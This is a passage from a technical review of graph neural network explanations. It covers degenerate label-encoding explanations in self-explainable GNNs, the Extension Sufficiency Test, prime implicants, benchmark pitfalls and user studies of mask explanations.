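The repairs above all deal with a GNN that learned from whole graphs and then has to respond to parts of them. A self-explainable GNN avoids that mismatch by making every prediction from a subgraph, in training and afterwards. An extractor e reads the whole graph G and selects a subgraph R, and a classifier g predicts the label from R:

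f(G) = g(e(G))

Training adjusts both parts together, usually with a penalty that keeps R small. LECI, GSAT and CIGA, which appeared in the Motif2 experiment above, work this way. The classifier bases its prediction on the same R that the user sees, so it seems that R must show what the prediction depended on. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption on several such models in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* and found limitations in both the models and the faithfulness measures.

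The extractor is the weak point because it processes the whole graph before selecting a subgraph. It can therefore predict the label and encode it in its choice of subgraph.

### A code made of green and violet nodes

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset called RBGV. Each graph has red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green node and one violet node with no edges. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. The green and violet nodes do not affect the label.

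Now suppose the extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier predicts "negative" when it receives the green node and "positive" for the violet one. For a graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, the extractor selects green and the classifier correctly predicts "negative". This GNN is always right, but its explanations never contain a red or blue node, so a user would conclude that green nodes make a graph negative.

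Azzolin and colleagues call such an explanation degenerate because it signals the predicted label but is unrelated to how the model computed it. The meanings of the two colours are also arbitrary. A second GNN could use violet for negative and green for positive with the same accuracy, and its explanations would be the reverse of the first one's.

A definition from Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, makes the problem precise. An explanation encodes the label if

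P(label | the graph contains R, and the extractor selected R) ≠ P(label | the graph contains R)

Every RBGV graph contains a green node, so if half of the graphs are negative, learning that a graph contains one leaves the probability of "negative" at 0.5. Learning that the extractor selected the green node raises it to 1, so all the information about the label comes from the selection.

### One selected feature can be enough

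This problem also occurs outside graphs. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied explainers that train a selector and a predictor together. One of these, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel of each image. No single pixel contains enough information about a digit to allow that accuracy. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the class in the pixel's position, which the predictor had learned to decode.

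They also proved that the training objective rewards this. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than features, and the penalty grows with the number of selected features. Then the best solution selects at most one feature per input. A 28 by 28 pixel image has 784 possible single-pixel selections, and encoding ten digits takes only ten of them.

In a related failure, the selector omits a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. If a blood test for troponin shows heart damage, heart imaging is informative, and if the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin result to choose the appropriate image but leave troponin out of its selection. In three synthetic tests with a feature of this kind, L2X and a similar method,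 INVASE, selected it between 24% and 62% of the time, although it mattered for every input.

### The anchor-set theorem

A pixel's fixed position can serve as a code, but the nodes of a graph have no fixed order, so a code needs nodes that the classifier can recognise. Azzolin and colleagues therefore define an anchor set, which has one node z_y for each label y. Every graph must contain all of these nodes. In RBGV, the green and violet nodes form an anchor set.

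Their theorem makes three further assumptions:

- The graph fully determines the true label, φ(G).
- The extractor is hard, so each node gets either a weight of 1 or a fixed low value.
- The extractor selects at least one node.

Under these assumptions, the following pair achieves the lowest possible expected loss for five self-explainable designs (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN):

e(G) = z_φ(G)  and  g(z_y) = y

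The proof goes through each design's loss in turn. For SMGNN, the loss is

classification loss + (λ₁/|V|) Σ p_u + (λ₂/|V|) Σ H(p_u)

where |V| is the number of nodes, p_u is the weight on node u, and H(p_u) is the same kind of entropy penalty that GNNExplainer uses. The classifier is always right and fully confident, so the classification loss is zero. Every weight is 0 or 1, so the entropy penalty is also zero. One node has a weight of 1, so the size penalty is λ₁/|V|. Only an empty explanation would cost less, and the third assumption rules that out.

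The size penalty can strongly favour the code, as it does in the graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes. An explanation needs at least 20 red nodes to guarantee the label "negative" whatever someone deletes from the rest of the graph, because the 20 blue nodes could outnumber any fewer. With λ₁ = 0.4, one of the settings in the experiments, the penalty is 0.154 for those 20 red nodes and 0.008 for the green node alone.

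GSAT's penalty instead compares each weight with a baseline r:

p_u log(p_u / r) + (1 − p_u) log((1 − p_u) / (1 − r))

This is zero when p_u = r and −log r when p_u = 1, so selecting one node and leaving the others at r is again the option with the lowest penalty. But nodes at r still have some weight, so GSAT's classifier can receive information from outside the highlighted subgraph. A classifier that counted the colours from these weakened nodes could reach the same loss as one that used the code. The theorem shows that a degenerate solution is among the best ones, but not that training will find it.

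The classifier can also learn the code easily, since a single linear layer can map two recognisable nodes to two labels. The extractor has the difficult job of solving the whole task.

The theorem extends to codes made of larger subgraphs, none of which has to appear in every graph. Each label needs its own collection of subgraphs, and each graph must contain at least one from its label's collection. If the real explanation is at least as large as every subgraph in the code, the code's expected loss is no higher than the real explanation's. Background patches in images or common atoms in molecules could therefore serve the same purpose as green and violet nodes. Someone who controls the training can also plant such explanations, usually with little loss of accuracy.

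### Testing many larger subgraphs

Standard scores can fail to flag the green node as a misleading explanation. Fidelity− runs the whole GNN on that node alone. The extractor finds no red or blue nodes, treats the tie as negative and selects green, so the prediction stays the same. Robust Fidelity− deletes edges, which doesn't change the node counts. Fidelity+ deletes the green node, so the classifier has no code to base a prediction on and the node looks necessary. In a sense it is, because the classifier does respond to it. Necessity scores are poorly suited to this problem because removing a code disrupts the prediction no matter what the code is made of.

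Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST):

EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d(f(G), f(G′))

G′ is any graph within the original that contains the explanation, and d measures how much the output changes. EST keeps the explanation, deletes nodes and edges from the rest in many combinations, and reports the largest change. Since there are usually too many combinations to try, the experiments used 50 random ones per explanation. Each keeps about half of the nodes outside the explanation, then about half of the remaining edges outside it.

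In the graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, keeping a random half of the coloured nodes leaves more blue than red about 6% of the time. With fifty draws, there is about a 95% chance that at least one changes the label and exposes the green node. Taking the maximum over the draws matters because their average would be about 0.06, which looks like a very good score.

The same arithmetic shows when EST fails. With 60 red and 20 blue nodes, only about one draw in a million leaves more blue than red, so 50 draws will almost certainly miss the problem. In a graph with no blue nodes, no deletion can change the label, so the green node would pass even if EST tried every combination.

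Azzolin and colleagues tested the scores on explanations they knew were degenerate. A score rejected an explanation if any of the score's edits changed the predicted label or left the GNN close to undecided. On RBGV, EST rejected 48% to 49% of the explanations, Fidelity− 12% to 32% and robust Fidelity− 0% to 11%. With more draws, EST's rate for GSAT rose to about 65%, while the other scores improved little. In a separate check, EST rejected only 1% to 7% of explanations that contained all the information needed for the prediction. A score that replaces the rest of the graph with part of another graph rejected 35% to 93% of these good explanations, so its high rejection rates on degenerate explanations are much weaker evidence that it can detect them.

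EST can still reject a faithful explanation. Deleting half of a molecule's atoms usually leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data, and EST rejects the explanation if even one of 50 responses is strange. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to let a misleading explanation pass.

EST also can't detect padding. Like Fidelity−, it gives the whole graph a perfect score. More generally, adding nodes or edges to an explanation leaves fewer combinations to test, so with complete testing the score can only improve or stay the same. Because EST only deletes parts of the graph, it can't test whether a prediction depends on something being absent. For the GNN described earlier, which predicts "ring" whenever it detects no house, any mask for a ring graph can pass.

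### What ordinary training produces

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether degenerate explanations arise without anyone deliberately planting them. They trained three designs with their usual losses, choosing settings that favoured small explanations. The datasets were RBGV, the larger set of mutagenicity molecules, MNISTsp and SST2P. MNISTsp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of image patches. SST2P is a set of short texts labelled by sentiment, and each of its graphs includes one comma and one full stop as separate nodes that carry no information about the label. The last three columns give the percentage of explanations rejected under each score.

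| Dataset | GNN | Test accuracy (%) | EST | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Mutagenicity | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
| Mutagenicity | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
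| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

GSAT classified every RBGV test graph correctly, yet EST rejected 59% of its explanations. In the run that the paper shows in detail, GSAT typically highlighted one red node for a negative graph and one blue node for a positive graph. This is more informative than the green and violet code because it shows relevant colours, but it does not show that the GNN has to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes. Fidelity− rejected under 1% of the explanations in this run, since a single blue node outnumbers zero red ones.

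The other two designs did use the irrelevant nodes. In one run, DIR highlighted the violet node for negative graphs and usually a single blue node for positive ones. In one SMGNN run, the explanations for negative graphs were the green and violet nodes, and those for positive graphs gave no node any weight. The theorem excludes empty explanations, but when there are only two labels, selecting nothing can signal one of them. Fidelity− accepted all of the run's explanations for negative graphs, while EST rejected 99%. Robust Fidelity− rejected 98%, which is surprising because edges are irrelevant to the task. This GNN's predictions evidently depended on the edges, so it was not simply counting colours.

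On MNISTsp, GSAT highlighted the digit and some of the background, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 against the digit. SMGNN highlighted background patches and scored 0.43, which is worse than chance. On SST2P, SMGNN picked out emotional words, while DIR often picked punctuation and words such as "the". GSAT passed every test on SST2P by giving every word a weight near 1, so its explanation was the whole text.

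On mutagenicity, GSAT and SMGNN tended to highlight individual atoms, such as carbons, that are common in both classes. EST's high rejection rates there are harder to interpret because they may partly reflect how the GNNs respond to broken molecules.

The table doesn't show how common degenerate explanations are in practice, because the researchers tested conditions where such explanations were likely. For example, DIR selects a fixed share of the nodes, which they cut from 50% to 1% on RBGV and from 60% to 10% on SST2P. But they left GSAT's settings unchanged from its standard training, so the concern is not limited to small explanations.

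### Explanations that change on a second run

Weakening the size penalty causes a different problem. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that when the pressure towards small explanations is weak, the explanations include irrelevant edges, which differ between GNNs trained from different random starts. EST can't detect this padding. A user who adjusts the penalty therefore risks padded explanations if it is too weak and degenerate ones if it is too strong.

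Running the GNN on its own explanation can reveal some of the padding. If R contains what matters, we might expect the extractor to select R again when given only R. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that it often selects something else, mainly because the weights change on edges that the known answers mark as unimportant. They fine-tuned GNNs with an extra loss, the absolute difference between the first and second masks, and report better explanations on several measures.

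Tai and colleagues argue that faithfulness, which they define as f(R) = f(G), leads to this kind of self-consistency. But two different subgraphs can produce the same prediction, so a GNN can satisfy their definition and still change its explanation. Self-consistency does imply faithfulness, because if the extractor selects the same subgraph both times, the classifier receives the same input and must make the same prediction. Self-consistency therefore guarantees a perfect Fidelity−, but the degenerate green-node explanation also has a perfect Fidelity−. It is perfectly self-consistent too, since the GNN selects the green node again when it runs on that node alone.

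*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* attributes the changes to message passing. Masking some edges alters the messages that nodes receive, which alters the node representations that the extractor uses to calculate edge weights. The paper hypothesizes that some edges keep their weights because those weights depend on stable features of the nodes at each end, while other weights change because they depend mostly on the surrounding edges.

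In a test with SMGNN on BA-2motifs, the motif edges were mostly stable when the size penalty was mild, but as the penalty increased, changes in their weights increasingly followed changes in neighbouring edges. Accuracy fell from around 95–97% to 93% at a penalty of 0.5 and 81% at 1. This fits the hypothesis, although a correlation can't show that edges fall into distinct groups.

The paper's repair, Self-Denoising, lowers the weight of edges that change between runs. If m₁ and m₂ are an edge's weights in the first and second runs, its new weight is

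max(0, (1 − η |m₁ − m₂|) × m₁)

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that drops from 0.9 to 0.4 gets a new weight of 0.45, while an edge that stays at 0.8 keeps its weight and now ranks higher.

The method improved agreement with the known answers in all 16 combinations of four GNN designs and four datasets, by up to 3.9 percentage points. It added 4–6% to the computing time, compared with about 400% for combining five separately trained GNNs. The results for Fidelity− were mixed, and with a graph attention network on mutagenicity, for example, Fidelity− worsened from 0.37% to 1.22%. The method therefore makes explanations more plausible, but the evidence that it makes them more faithful is weaker.

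### What changes when the classifier is fixed

A post-hoc explainer works with an already trained GNN, so the two can't learn a shared code. Suppose the GNN counts the colours in RBGV. Given only the violet node, it counts no more blue nodes than red, so it predicts "negative". No explainer can make violet mean "positive" without changing the GNN.

The explainer can still use the GNN's existing responses. A single blue node is enough to make the GNN predict "positive", and any single node that isn't blue, including the green one, is enough for "negative". A search that rewards small masks will favour these, as GNNExplainer's did in the coloured-edge counting task. Post-hoc masks can therefore hide the count much as GSAT's did.

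The risk is greater when a GNN's predictions on fragments don't follow the rule it uses on whole graphs. If a GNN happened to predict "negative" for a lone green node and "positive" for a lone violet one, a post-hoc explainer could find and use the same code that a self-explainable GNN uses. Jethani and colleagues point out more generally that training the predictor with the selector allows encoding, while keeping the original predictor means relying on its output for unfamiliar inputs.

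Post-hoc explainers also have the information needed to use such a code. *Don't be fooled* (2023) separates explainers that receive the label from those that receive only the input. GNNExplainer is in the first group because it fits its mask to the predicted label. PGExplainer doesn't need the label as a separate input because it takes the GNN's final node representations as input.

Jethani and colleagues train a new predictor on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. The choice of hidden features then carries no information about the label, so the predictor can't learn to read the label from that choice. They use this kind of predictor to score explanations (EVAL-X) and to train an explainer (REAL-X). Under EVAL-X, the accuracy from L2X's single pixels fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The accuracy from REAL-X's selections fell only from 93.8%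 to 86.7%.

This doesn't remove every kind of encoding. Puli and colleagues made images from four patches, in which a colour determined which of two animal photographs set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always chose the relevant photograph over the colour, so users couldn't learn why that photograph mattered. EVAL-X still rated these selections above an explanation that always showed the same photograph position and so encoded nothing. Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for information about the label in the selection itself, and it rated the fixed-position explanation higher.

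EVAL-X can also give good scores to explanations that don't reflect how the model makes its predictions. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), ten-word explanations of movie reviews reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, above the cutoff for detecting encoding. The only information they used from the model was its predicted labels, so they couldn't have reflected how it arrived at them.

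Azzolin and colleagues doubt that random hiding would work for graphs. Hiding half the nodes of an RBGV graph can leave more blue nodes than red in a graph labelled negative, which gives the new predictor contradictory examples. This is a serious problem if the hidden nodes are deleted from the input. But if the input indicates that nodes are hidden, the examples are consistent, and the predictor can learn how likely each label is given the visible part.

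The same distinction matters for the repairs that adapt a copy of the GNN. F-Fidelity fine-tunes its copy with random parts missing, so the copy can't learn to read the label from which parts are missing. GInX-Eval deletes the parts that an explainer selected, so its fine-tuned GNN could learn to do this. STORE trains its copy on graphs that give high weights to the explainer's selections, so the copy could learn to read the label from those selections. On datasets with known answers, STORE made the explanations more accurate, which is evidence that its copy mostly didn't learn to read the label from selections of irrelevant parts there.

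## When no small subgraph shows what the model depends on

Some predictions depend on the whole graph, on a count, or on something that is missing. No small highlighted subgraph can show the reason for these predictions, so the better searches, scores and training methods that might fix the failures described so far would not help.

### GNNs that respond to every edge

In their study of faithfulness scores, Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the GNN's output. It is strictly necessary if every change to the explanation affects the output, and strictly faithful if it is both. They prove that for an injective GNN with two labels, only one explanation is strictly faithful. That explanation is everything within L steps of the node in node classification with L layers, and the whole graph in graph classification.

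A GNN is injective if it never gives two different computation graphs the same output. Designers have reason to want this property because a GNN needs it to match the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart.

To prove this, suppose an explanation leaves out one edge of the computation graph. Deleting that edge gives the GNN a different input, so an injective GNN must give a different output, if only slightly, and the explanation is not strictly sufficient. The full computation graph is both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary, since nothing outside it can affect the prediction and any change inside it alters the output. Adding more distant edges would break strict necessity, because changing them has no effect on the output.

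The four-node example from the first section shows how small the effects can be. After three rounds, A's value is 4a + 5b + 3c + d, where a, b, c and d are the nodes' starting numbers. Raising D's number from 5 to 5.01 raises A's value from 9 to 9.01, and under the strict definition even this small change means the explanation must include D.

A strictly faithful explanation of an injective GNN therefore gives no information about what the GNN learned, because a GNN with random weights would have the same explanation as a trained one. The proof covers only edits that delete or alter parts of the graph. If edits can also add parts, a strictly faithful explanation may not exist, because an edit could insert the pattern for the other label.

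Azzolin and colleagues suggest settling for explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the computation graph. These depend on the model's weights, so they can be informative. However, someone has to decide how much change in the output to ignore, and small effects can add up. If deleting any one of the 21 bonds outside an explanation lowers a probability by 0.01, each bond looks negligible, but deleting all of them could lower it by 0.21. A user can infer that the highlighted bonds account for most of the output under the edits tested, but not that the others had no effect.

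On some data, even a good approximation may have to be large. Azzolin and colleagues tested three GNNs that select a subgraph on LBAPcore, a set of molecules, and SST2, a set of sentences represented as grammar trees. The explanations tended to give nearly the same weight to every part of the graph. Focusing on a small part also had no clear benefit, since a GNN without a selection step scored 69.7 on LBAPcore, where the three selective GNNs scored 69–71, and 79.7 on SST2, where they scored 76–83.

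They then forced two of the GNNs, LECI and GSAT, to give every edge a weight of exactly 0 or 1. Accuracy hardly changed, but faithfulness fell on both datasets, so these hard masks described the models less accurately even though they look more decisive. On LBAPcore, faithfulness dropped from 43 to 24 for LECI and from 40 to 28 for GSAT, on a scale where 100 is best.

When a mask's weights are nearly equal, a picture of the top ten edges is mostly arbitrary, and users need to see the spread of the weights to notice this. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues warn that users may assume every node or feature in a mask is responsible for the prediction, even when a feature is just as common outside the mask.

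### Two rules with the same smallest subgraph

The theorem does not apply if we count only label changes, because the output can change slightly while the label stays the same. Small explanations are then possible again, but they may not identify the rule the GNN follows.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of small explanation. A trivial explanation is a smallest subgraph that gets the original label on its own. A prime implicant is a subgraph that keeps this label whichever other parts of the full graph are added to it, and that contains no smaller subgraph with the same property.

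Consider two rules for labelling a graph positive:

- The graph has at least one edge.
- Every node has at least one edge.

A triangle is positive under both rules. So is a single edge with its two end nodes, which makes any one edge of the triangle a trivial explanation for either rule. To test whether that edge is also a prime implicant, we put back the third node without its edges. The graph still has an edge, so it stays positive under the first rule. But the third node is isolated, so the graph is negative under the second. A prime implicant for the second rule has to include two edges, which together reach all three nodes.

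| Rule | Trivial explanation | Prime implicant | Label if an isolated node joins the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one edge | One edge | One edge | Positive |
| Every node has an edge | One edge | Two edges | Negative |

A user who sees one highlighted edge can infer that the GNN would give that edge alone the same label, but not which rule the GNN follows or what it would predict if the graph gained an isolated node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that these two rules have the same trivial explanations for every graph they label the same way, so collecting more of these explanations doesn't help.

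They also prove that several self-explainable designs, including GSAT, have the lowest expected loss exactly when their explanations are trivial. The proof assumes that the GNN is always right, that its masks are hard, and that its classifier applies the true rule to any subgraph it receives. The last assumption rules out degenerate explanations such as the green and violet nodes. The training objective therefore favours subgraphs that may be compatible with several rules, even without a code.

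The two kinds of explanation are the same when a graph is positive because it contains some pattern, such as a house. Adding more of the original graph can't remove the house, so the smallest subgraph that gets the label is also a prime implicant. This favours self-explainable GNNs, since many practical tasks depend on motifs. The argument doesn't extend to rules about every node, like the second one above.

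Prime implicants are more informative, but they can be large. In a 30-atom molecule, an explanation under the second rule must reach every atom, which takes at least 15 bonds. They are also hard to find, because checking even one 10-bond candidate in a 31-bond molecule means considering about two million ways of deleting some of the other 21 bonds. The Extension Sufficiency Test from the previous section samples a few of the resulting graphs, so it can reject a candidate but can't prove that one is a prime implicant. If the GNN gives a single broken molecule a different label, the explanation has to grow, even if a chemist would never care about that fragment.

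### Several sufficient subgraphs and predictions based on counts

A graph can have many prime implicants. If a GNN assigns a label when it detects motif A or motif B, and a graph contains both, each motif is a prime implicant. Azzolin and colleagues show that sufficiency and necessity then have different requirements. An explanation has perfect sufficiency if and only if it contains a whole prime implicant, and necessity above zero if and only if it includes some part of every prime implicant.

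Motif A alone is therefore perfectly sufficient but has zero necessity. The rule "at least one edge" is a more extreme case. In a graph with 31 edges, any single edge is perfectly sufficient, but the label changes only when all 31 are deleted, so only the whole set has any necessity. The harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity is zero for a single edge, even though it is the best possible short explanation.

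If an explanation showing motif A has passed a test of sufficiency, the user can infer that A is enough for the label, but not that the GNN ignored motif B or that removing A would change the prediction. Searching again with A excluded, as Zorro can do, may reveal B.

A label that depends on counts has far more alternative explanations. In the graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, where the label depends on which colour is more common, any 20 of the red nodes are enough to guarantee the label. There are about 30 million ways to choose those 20, and an explainer would show one. The user would see 20 red nodes and no blue ones, although 20 red nodes are needed because there are 20 blue ones.

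Real data can lead to rules of this kind. Müller and colleagues trained their decision-tree GNN on PROTEINS, where the task is to recognise enzymes. The last layer counted the nodes that represented certain chemical structures and predicted "enzyme" if there were not too many. The connections between parts of the protein made no difference, so there would be no important edges for an edge mask to identify. An ordinary GNN might learn something else from the same data, but they note that simple counting can outperform traditional GNNs on this dataset.

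Their model can also convert its rules into a heat map. It divides the credit for a count equally among the nodes counted, so each of 40 nodes gets a fortieth. The heat map shows which nodes the model counted, but the threshold appears only in the decision tree. The user would need that threshold to predict the model's behaviour on another protein.

For counts, a written rule is therefore a better explanation than a highlighted subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues propose Dual-Channel GNNs, which combine a self-explainable GNN with a readable rule that does not use the edges. The rule could express a comparison such as "more blue than red", and the subgraph could show structural patterns. On three synthetic and five real datasets, these models performed as well as or better than widely used self-explainable GNNs. However, this approach requires training a new model and doesn't explain an existing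 GNN.

### Predictions that depend on something missing

Suppose a graph has three nodes, u₁, u₂ and u₃, and its only edge joins u₁ and u₂. Under the rule "every node has an edge", the graph is negative because u₃ is isolated. Azzolin and colleagues point out that any single node is a trivial explanation, since a node is isolated when the GNN receives it alone. An explainer could therefore highlight u₁, even though u₁ has an edge in the full graph and is not the reason for the label.

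The only prime implicant is u₃. This is the right node, but it doesn't show why the graph is negative. The reason is that u₃ has no edge, and a mask can highlight only what is in the graph. A user could easily conclude that something about u₃ itself, perhaps one of its features, made the graph negative. To discover the real reason, someone would have to add an edge to u₃ and see the label change, which deletion tests never do.

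If a GNN's prediction depends on a pattern being absent from the entire graph, there may be no right node to highlight. For example, suppose a GNN predicts "ring" whenever it detects no house. For a ring graph, even an empty explanation counts as sufficient, because it contains no house. If an explainer highlights the ring anyway, the user can't infer that the GNN recognises rings. A better test is to give the GNN graphs with neither motif and see whether it still predicts "ring".

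A mask may omit evidence against a prediction even though that evidence is present in the graph. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* tested this on a benchmark designed around negative evidence. GNNExplainer gave the opposing edges a weight of zero, the same as irrelevant edges. The paper's own method, which assigns positive and negative scores, recovered the right answer. With two labels, a simple remedy is to run GNNExplainer again for the other label. This is less reliable with more labels, because a GNN can learn evidence for one label separately from evidence against another.

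### When the planted answer is wrong for the model

Benchmarks with planted motifs assume that each graph has one right subgraph and that the GNN uses it. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) identified several ways these assumptions can fail, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* summarises them.

A good explainer can look bad when the GNN doesn't use the evidence that a benchmark expects. A GNN can be biased towards one label and need evidence only for the other, like a GNN that recognises only houses. It can also use just part of a motif, which Faber and colleagues call redundant evidence. Suppose a GNN recognises a house by the three edges of its roof triangle. An explainer that shows exactly those edges finds three of the house's six edges, a recall of 50%. An explainer that shows the whole house gets 100%, although its explanation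 is less faithful.

A GNN may also have learned the task poorly, in which case the explainer gets the blame for the GNN's mistakes. Or the GNN's design may force it to use other parts of the graph. For example, the output of a GNN that averages over all nodes depends on the size of the graph as well as the motif.

The remaining pitfall makes a useless explainer look good. If the planted answer is always close to the node being classified, a method can find it by highlighting the nearest nodes. Amara et al. (2022) found in *GraphFramEx* that personalized PageRank did best on the synthetic benchmarks they tested. This method starts a random walk at one node, keeps returning to it, and ranks the other nodes by how often the walk visits them. It never runs the GNN, so its score can't be evidence that it found what the GNN used. Gradient-based methods did better on tasks with more complex graph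 structure.

Despite the title of their paper, Faber and colleagues did not give up on known answers. They built three benchmarks to avoid these pitfalls:

- In Infection, a node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node, and the right explanation is the path between them.
- In Community, the explanation should come from the densely connected group that contains the node.
- In Negative Evidence, the GNN compares the numbers of neighbours of two colours, so some neighbours count against the label.

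They tested several gradient-based methods, GNNExplainer and another explainer called PGM-Explainer, and none did well on all three.

Even these tasks don't always have a single right subgraph. In the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, the default GNN has four layers, so it can't detect an infected node five steps away. It has to assign the label "five or more" when it finds no infection within four steps, which leaves no path to highlight. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* therefore left those nodes out, along with nodes that had more than one correct path. The other labels also depend partly on absence, because a node is three steps from an infection only if no infected node is closer. The path shows the nearest infection, but the user has to remember that the GNN also had to rule out a closer one.

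Fontanesi and colleagues found two datasets besides BA-2motifs that a GNN can solve perfectly from the average number of edges per node. In BA2grid, this average is at most 1.93 in one class and at least 2.20 in the other. A fourth dataset, HouseColors, lacks this shortcut. Its label depends on whether a house is green or blue, and the averages run from 2.03 to 2.35 in both classes. On HouseColors, explanations from Integrated Gradients and CAM scored at least 0.94 against the planted houses for all three GNN designs. The low scores on the other datasets therefore probably came from GNNs that had learned a different rule, rather than from a general weakness in those explainers.

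This suggests that a better way to use planted motifs is to train two GNNs that should have learned different rules and check whether their explanations differ. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2023) did this with the MixMotif dataset, and PGExplainer failed to expose the bias, as noted earlier. If an explainer passes, the result still applies only to the kind of bias the researchers built in.

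More careful benchmarks haven't shown any one method to be clearly best. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* introduced a graph generator that takes into account the recommendations by Faber and colleagues. SubgraphX did best on the generated graphs, but gradient-based methods did best on three real datasets that the researchers had modified to give each graph a unique explanation. The explainers also did badly when the correct explanation was a large subgraph, as it would be for many of the rules discussed above.

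Human annotations are still useful. Plausibility depends on human judgment, so comparing a mask with reliable annotations tests it more directly than any score based on the GNN's output. If chemists have carefully marked the part of each molecule that makes it mutagenic, a close match means the explanation agrees with chemical knowledge. *BAGEL* measures plausibility this way, using parts of the input that people marked as reasons for the label. But the annotations have to be good, and the dispute over NH2 shows that even widely used ones can be doubtful.

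As the first section explained, whether an explanation matches what chemists expect doesn't show what the GNN relied on. If the GNN really depends on a molecule's size, a faithful explanation should differ from what the chemists expect, and that difference would be the most useful thing they could learn from it.

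## What people conclude from mask explanations

A chemist may reject a faithful mask because it looks odd, or accept a misleading one because it highlights a familiar nitro group. The second mistake is probably easier to make.

Researchers have mostly studied how people interpret mask explanations by asking them whether they like the explanations, trust them, or feel they understand the model better. Someone can give high ratings on all three and still be unable to predict what the GNN would do with another graph, or to notice when an explanation is wrong.

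Few researchers had studied what people conclude from mask explanations by 2024. In *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues (2024) found only two papers on helping people understand GNN explanations. They also point out that subgraphs are hard to read, because changing the layout can make the same subgraph look like a different one, and following many connections at once is tiring.

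### Ratings and preferences

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, showed ten people with Google Scholar experience a GNN's predictions for five papers in the Cora citation network. For each paper, the researchers prepared one subgraph that closely reproduced the GNN's original label probabilities and one that did not. Participants saw the full graph, the subgraph and two versions of the subgraph with different parts removed, each next to a histogram of the GNN's output. They rated from 1 to 5 how well the subgraph reproduced the original prediction, how important each removed part was, and how willing they were to accept the subgraph's probabilities.

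People were much more willing to accept the subgraphs that reproduced the prediction. Acceptance was highest when removing part of such a subgraph also changed the output a lot. But people could see the histograms, so they could answer the first question by comparing two bar charts, without having to work out what the GNN would predict.

Participants also found a removed part more convincing as a cause when removing it had a larger effect relative to its size, whether or not the subgraph reproduced the prediction well. That is a reasonable way to judge, but distribution shift can also produce a large effect. Liu and colleagues warn that the part people accept as "the cause" may not be the only cause or the true one.

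Wu and colleagues ran the study with the most participants. They needed a human ranking of six explainers to check their score, which is based on generated completions. Seventy volunteers each answered 10 questions drawn from a pool of 32 movie reviews. They saw a sentence, its sentiment and several explanations as word graphs, with the more important parts in darker colours, and picked one or more as the best. Causal Screening ranked first and GNNExplainer fourth.

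The volunteers were asked which explanation best showed why a sentence was negative or positive, which they could judge from the English alone. The instructions gave the example "is more of an ordeal than an amusement" and suggested that the best explanation was the one highlighting "ordeal". If the GNN had relied on "than", a faithful mask would have lost the vote. The study therefore measured plausibility. The new score had a rank correlation of 0.714 with the volunteers' ranking, compared with 0.657 for running the GNN on the explanation alone. That is the smallest difference possible with six explainers, so the study also gave little support to the new score.

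In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) asked 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners directly about trust. The participants saw explanations of predictions about basketball players' salaries and films' ratings in three formats: GNNExplainer's subgraph with a chart of feature scores, a written narrative, or both. After each explanation, they rated their agreement with eight statements, such as "This explanation increased my trust in the model's prediction."

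The combined format scored higher than the subgraph and chart on all eight statements. Average trust was 4.2 out of 5 compared with 3.3, and average confidence in the prediction was 3.9 compared with 3.0. Nineteen of the 20 participants called the narratives a useful addition. However, the language model GPT-4o wrote the narratives from GNNExplainer's output, the prediction and information about the data, with no further evidence about how the GNN worked, so the extra trust came from the presentation.

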